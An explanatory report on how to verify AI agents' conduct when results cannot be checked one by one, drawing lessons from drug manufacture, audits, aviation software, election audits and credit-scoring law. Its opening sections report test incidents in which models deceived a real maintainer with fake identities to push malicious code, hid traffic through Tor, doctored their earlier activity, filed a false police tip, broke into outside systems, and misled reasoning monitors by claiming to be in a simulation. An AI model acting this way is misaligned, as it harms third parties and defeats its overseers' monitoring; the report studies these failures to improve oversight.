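In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven AI models. The models had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, in a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters against misuse to see the models' full abilities.

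AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and affected or targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm.

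AISI would check the result of a run by comparing the agent's flag with the correct one. An agent that had deceived a stranger during the run could return the same flag as one that hadn't. If it returned no flag, the run would look like an ordinary failure.

AISI discovered the behaviour because its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff read the agent's records, found the proposed code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the other runs by hand and with automated scans. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests.

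AISI was partly lucky to catch this behaviour, since it had no monitoring designed to watch agents during the test. If the agent hadn't used Tor, the behaviour might have continued for longer. The project's public page alone could also have misled an investigator, because after someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

#### Actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases. The company's models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

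In a test, Anthropic instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to report a sighting it had invented. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions," according to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

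A check that the model had completed a task on the page would have counted the false tip as a success. The notification email went to spam, and according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until 28 September, when Anthropic found evidence of it that had been in its test logs for 72 days. The police called the delay unacceptable, and Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

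#### Searching the logs

Companies now have so many logs that they need AI systems to search them, and these searches can miss things too. In September, Anthropic (2026) assessed four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 records had found three of them. The fourth was in a set of records that the search had missed and that Anthropic discovered only while assembling material for METR.

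Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The company also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true.

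Finding an action in a log doesn't undo it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only six showed where someone could step in before an action, and two explained how to recover afterwards. The sample wasn't representative, and developers may have controls they don't publish. Still, a record would have done little to help the maintainer in AISI's test if the malicious code had gone in. Restricting what an agent can reach prevents some of these actions whether or not anyone reads the log, and AISI is adding finer controls on network access.

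### Can outsiders judge a claim of low risk?

Developers use logs, tests and other internal evidence to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which don't act as people intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The argument depends partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

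Nobody can confirm such a rating by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, because even if the risk were far too high, a catastrophe might still be unlikely within a few months. Outsiders therefore have to judge the evidence behind the rating, some of which is private.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

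The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have followed every step of the argument and still trusted the monitoring too much.

The reviewers worked only from the report, without the wider access that METR had in a later assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

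In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November METR published a later assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it discloses in the assessment that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

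Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. That is better than relying on the company alone, since METR can disagree with the company and did. But it is much weaker than the evidence for the Riemann proof, which anyone with a large enough computer could check.

### How often do agents do this?

One incident is enough to show that a failure can happen, just as one counterexample refutes a conjecture. AISI's test showed that models can deceive strangers without being told to, but it is much harder to estimate how often they do.

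Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. But the runs were all attempts at one kind of difficult exercise, with open internet access and no filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

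Anthropic's earlier search found three incidents among 141,000 records. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate differs from the previous figure by a factor of nearly 5,000, partly because Anthropic counted successful break-ins and its records covered many models and exercises. Neither figure estimates the rate for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight.

Researchers can repeat a scenario many times to get a more precise rate, but only for that scenario. When Anthropic recreated a security exercise that had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. In October, AISI reported that in its own replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The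 newer models may behave better in general, or they may do so partly because they recognise a test. Replays are more useful for finding causes. For example, AISI found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

Estimating the rate of harmful actions in ordinary use requires a random sample of ordinary logs and a monitor with a known detection rate. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions and finds eight, the best estimate is that there were ten. According to *AI Safety Assessment*, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* includes a detection rate above 80%, but that rate comes from artificial scenarios. The detection rate could be much lower for real cases like the Mythos 5 incident, where the model's reasoning misled the monitor.

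## Professional rules: what is required when results cannot be checked one by one

A drug company can't test every tablet it sells, because testing a tablet destroys it. Auditors can't trace every payment a large company makes, and nobody can fly a plane long enough to find the rarest faults in its software. People in these fields had to decide long ago when to ask for evidence about the process, and wrote their decisions into rules. The rules show what experienced people settled on but don't prove that those people were right.

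### Drug manufacture

US drug makers relied only on tests of finished products to establish quality and sterility before 1978, according to Redica Systems, which sells data on drug inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now considers such tests inadequate on their own. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If all 100 pass, the 3/*n* rule puts the share of bad tablets below about 3%, but that could still mean nearly 60,000 bad tablets. If only 1,000 tablets were contaminated, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

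In the FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which is still its final guidance on the subject, the agency tells manufacturers that quality has to be "designed or built into the product", because inspection and testing alone can't guarantee it. It asks them to collect evidence, from the design of the process through to commercial production, that the process consistently delivers a good product. This happens in three stages:

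- **Process design.** The company works out how to make the drug, using what it learned during development and while increasing production.
- **Process qualification.** It shows that its actual factory and equipment can make the drug reproducibly.
- **Continued process verification.** It keeps collecting data during routine production to confirm that the process stays under control as materials, equipment and staff change.

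The company still has to test the output. The regulations require its samples to represent the batch and the batch to meet specifications set in advance. Process validation therefore combines statistical validation with a process audit. Earlier results show that the process works, and the production records show whether the company made this batch the same way.

The FDA also warns that successful qualification may not be enough if the company doesn't understand its process and what makes the product vary. Similarly, an AI developer who doesn't know what causes a model's occasional failures can't tell which changes to the model or its inputs would make them more common, even if the model passes its tests.

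The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. If a company doesn't follow good manufacturing practice, its drugs legally count as "adulterated", even if there is nothing wrong with them. Even without direct evidence of a defect, the FDA can ask a court to let officials seize them. But it usually advises patients who already take such a drug to continue, because stopping could be more dangerous than the added risk of a defective tablet.

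### When inspecting the product is enough

Factories need to validate only some of their processes. *Process Validation Guidance* (2004), published by the GHTF, a group of medical-device regulators and manufacturers, includes a decision tree for identifying which ones. If a company can verify the output by later monitoring or measurement, and verification alone would eliminate unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost, it can verify the output and keep the process under ordinary control. If either condition is not met, it should validate the process, or redesign the product or process.

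By this criterion, companies can usually rely on inspecting printed circuit boards and testing wiring harnesses. They should validate sterilisation and the sealing of sterile packs, because a pack opened for testing can't then be sold as sterile. Some faults also appear only when a patient is using the device.

For AI work, the best choice is often to redesign the product so that checking the output is enough. For example, a user can ask an AI system for a Lean proof instead of a bare claim that a theorem is true, or ask a program to return a certificate with its answer.

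Companies in all kinds of industries follow a similar rule in ISO 9001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) calls the world's most widely used quality management standard. ISO launched a new edition of the standard on 16 September 2026. According to Advisera's *ISO 9001:2015 vs. ISO 9001:2026*, clause 8.5.1 still requires companies to validate, and periodically revalidate, processes "where the resulting output cannot be verified by subsequent monitoring or measurement". *Through a Glass Darkly* (Nichols, 2025) notes that manufacturers commonly call these "special processes".

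The device regulators' question about cost matters for AI. A doctor could verify the iron report by repeating the whole search for trials, but this would take about as much work as writing the report. Under the decision tree, that is a reason to validate the process instead.

The aerospace version of the clause, reproduced in *8.5.1 Control of Production and Service Provision*, also requires companies that accept products from a sample to justify the sampling plan statistically and match it to how critical the product is. A reviewer who checks 1% of an AI system's answers should have to do the same, because 1% could be enough for product descriptions but far too little for drug doses.

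### Financial audits

An auditor can check some of a company's figures directly, for example by asking a customer to confirm a debt or counting the stock in a warehouse. Auditors call these checks *substantive procedures*. They can also test the company's *controls*, its arrangements for preventing and catching mistakes, such as having a second person approve each payment.

The FRC's *ISA UK 330* (2017, updated in 2022), the British version of the international standard, requires an auditor to test controls when the auditor plans to rely on them in deciding how much to check directly, or when "substantive procedures alone cannot provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Ciferi, an auditing blog, gives highly automated businesses as an example of the second case. If a computer starts, processes and records a transaction, the auditor may have nothing outside the system to compare the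 record with.

Testing controls is particularly useful for finding out whether something is missing. Suppose a shop reports 1,000 sales. An auditor can pick 50 from the list and look for the matching payments to test whether those sales took place. But no sample from the list can include a sale that the shop left off it. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, suggests that tests of controls may be the best response to the risk that revenue is incomplete, while substantive procedures may be best for the risk that recorded revenue never occurred.

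A larger sample wouldn't help with the missing sales. As Ciferi points out, an auditor gains nothing by extending a procedure that can't detect the problem. A till that numbers its receipts in order helps, because a missing receipt leaves a gap in the numbers. The auditor then has to test whether the till numbers every sale and whether staff can switch the numbering off.

The iron report has the same problem with omitted trials. Outside software that records each search the AI system runs and each trial it opens would serve the same purpose as the numbered till. Before relying on that record, an auditor would test it, perhaps by running a known set of searches and checking that they all appear.

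### Aviation software

Aviation regulators ask for evidence about how developers built a program because, as Butler and Finelli calculated, testing can't show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. The main guidance document is DO-178C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, a formal notice from the European regulator EASA, divides the guidance into objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that developers have met the objectives.

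Testing is only part of verification, which is one of six areas that Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists. The others are planning, development, configuration management, quality assurance, and contact with the certifying authority. Developers write plans before they start. Two examples from AFuzion's *DO-178C Introduction Whitepaper* are a plan for controlling versions, so that the team can recreate the software later, and a plan for independently auditing whether developers followed the agreed procedures.

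The amount of evidence required depends on how much harm a failure could do. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, the aim of this aviation software standard is confidence in proportion to the software's effect on safety. Developers of a flight-control program therefore have to provide more evidence than developers of a program whose failure would only inconvenience the crew. They also have to keep records that let an auditor trace each requirement through development.

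The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance, "but not the only means". However, a company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in every respect that applies.

A complete set of DO-178C records shows that the developers worked in a way regulators trust, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and how much the process reduces the risk is a matter of judgement. The approach is also difficult to apply to a neural network, because developers don't write separate lines of code for each requirement. An auditor can follow the training data and the tests, but usually can't identify which part of the network implements a given requirement.

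### Elections

A voting machine could miscount because of a bug or because someone tampered with it. Officials could inspect its software, as aviation regulators do, but an inspection may miss a fault, and officials also have to know that the machine ran the inspected version on election day. To avoid depending on the software, Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, recommend using only *software-independent* systems, in which an unnoticed software fault can never lead to "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome".

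*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) gives optical scanning as one example. Voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them. If the scanner miscounts, people can find the error by counting the ballots themselves. If a machine stores votes only in its memory, there are no paper ballots to check its count against.

#### How many ballots to check

Officials don't usually have to recount every paper ballot. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they check a random sample and continue to a full hand count if the sample doesn't support the result. With a risk limit of 5%, set in advance, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count if the announced winner didn't win.

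Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the scanners report 55,000 votes for Lopez and 45,000 for Meyer. The scanners also keep a record of how they read each ballot. Officials confirm that these records add up to the announced totals, then compare some of the records with the paper ballots.

If Lopez didn't win, the scanners must have misread at least 5,000 ballots, or one in 20, because misreading a Meyer vote as a Lopez vote changes the gap by two. If officials draw 59 ballots at random, the chance that they miss every misread one is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. In the simplest form of the audit, they accept the result if all 59 match and count every ballot by hand otherwise.

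A closer race needs a larger sample, because fewer errors could have changed the winner.

| Reported votes | Misread ballots if the result is wrong | Ballots to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 to 45,000 | At least 5,000 (5%) | 59 |
| 51,000 to 49,000 | At least 1,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 50,100 to 49,900 | At least 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 |

When the margin is a tenth as large, officials have to compare about ten times as many ballots. The number of voters hardly matters. If 10 million people had voted and the margin were still 10 percentage points, 59 ballots would be enough. Officials usually start with a somewhat larger sample so that one harmless mistake doesn't force a full count.

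The sample grows much faster as the margin narrows if the scanners keep no record of individual ballots. Officials can then check only how the sampled votes divide between the candidates. With a standard method and the same risk limit, they would need an average of about 600 ballots for a 10-point margin and about 15,000, or 25 times as many, for a 2-point margin.

#### What the ballots depend on

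As with Freivalds' test, the random draw has to come after the answer is fixed. Someone who controlled the scanners and knew in advance which 59 ballots officials would draw could record those correctly and change others.

The audit is also reliable only if the paper ballots are the ones the voters marked. Someone who swapped ballots in storage could make them agree with a false count. Officials therefore have to audit the custody of the ballots by checking seals, recording who handled each box, and comparing the number of ballots with the number of people who voted. This is a process audit, but observers from each party can watch a sealed box even though few of them could judge a scanner's code.

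Paper also creates a problem for voters with disabilities who can't mark or read it without help. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, written for the committee that drafts US voting standards, considers a hybrid system in which some machines would guard strongly against undetectable errors and others would give up that protection to offer the best available accessibility. The group concluded that undetectable errors would "remain plausible" if the standards did not change.

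Officials can ignore how the scanner works because the voters made a separate record that settles the right answer. An auditor of a fully automated business may have no such record, and so has to test the controls. Before asking for a full account of how an AI system did its work, it makes sense to ask whether anyone could create a separate record. For example, an AI system that transcribes paper forms can be audited almost exactly like an election, as long as someone keeps the forms.

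### Decisions about people

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically given her a poor credit rating, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the rating. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22).

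Under EU data protection law, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The CJEU held that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that handing over a complicated formula or algorithm does not meet this requirement. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

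The customer is entitled to this explanation even if the rating was accurate. It lets them contest the decision, for instance by showing that the company used an old address or someone else's debt. A record of accurate ratings would not help them do this, because it does not show which data the company used in their case.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for AI systems that write their own explanations, because a model's stated reasons can leave out what decided its answer. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which avoids this problem. Someone with access to the system can check such an explanation by changing the data and running the system again.

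The EU's AI Act adds a duty to keep records. Developers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for rating people's credit, must build them to log events automatically. The developer and the organisation using the system must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit rating, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

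A log could show which data the system received about the customer, but someone would still have to read it and turn it into an explanation. Anthropic's test logs contained the false tip to the Philadelphia police for 72 days before anyone noticed.

### Do process rules make anyone safer?

People often complain that rules like these produce paperwork instead of safety. *Compliance Is Not Waste*, a post on a quality management blog, describes companies where people assume compliance is a burden of working in a regulated industry. The post argues that this belief leads to real failures, but it provides no measurements.

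The FDA's inspection findings give the complaint some support. The list of findings in the FDA's *Improving US Drug and Medical Product Quality* begins with procedures that companies hadn't put in writing or didn't fully follow, and its fourth item is the absence of written procedures. These findings may be common partly because inspectors can easily spot a missing document. But the list also includes unsound laboratory controls and failures to investigate problems, either of which could let a bad drug reach patients. Counting violations is a poor way to measure danger, since a drug made in violation of the rules may, according to the FDA, still meet its specifications and carry minimal risk.

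In the forecasting tournament, people judged on results did better than people judged on process. This is another reason for doubt, but the tournament's results arrived within months. The professions in this section mostly require process evidence where results arrive too late or where nobody can check enough of them.

Regulators have partly accepted the complaint that prescribed procedures can include steps that achieve nothing. Jama Software describes how the DO-178 standards moved from prescribing procedures towards setting objectives, and the FDA lets each manufacturer decide how to implement the necessary controls. Companies can then drop those steps, but inspectors have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is good enough, which takes more skill than checking for a signature.

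Device makers and other manufacturers follow similar rules largely because regulators borrowed from existing standards. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) explains that the agency wanted its 1996 revision of the medical-device rules to be consistent with ISO 9001. Since 2 February 2026 the rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. Auditors developed their rules in a different field, so the fact that they also examine the process when checks of the result fall short is better evidence that professions reached this approach independently.

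Even stronger evidence would come from comparing defects with and without a rule, as the Swedish mammography trial compared screening with and without AI. A regulator could introduce a new rule at randomly chosen factories a year before the rest. The FDA's new device rules took effect for all covered manufacturers on the same day, so if defects become rarer, it will be hard to tell whether the rules were the reason.
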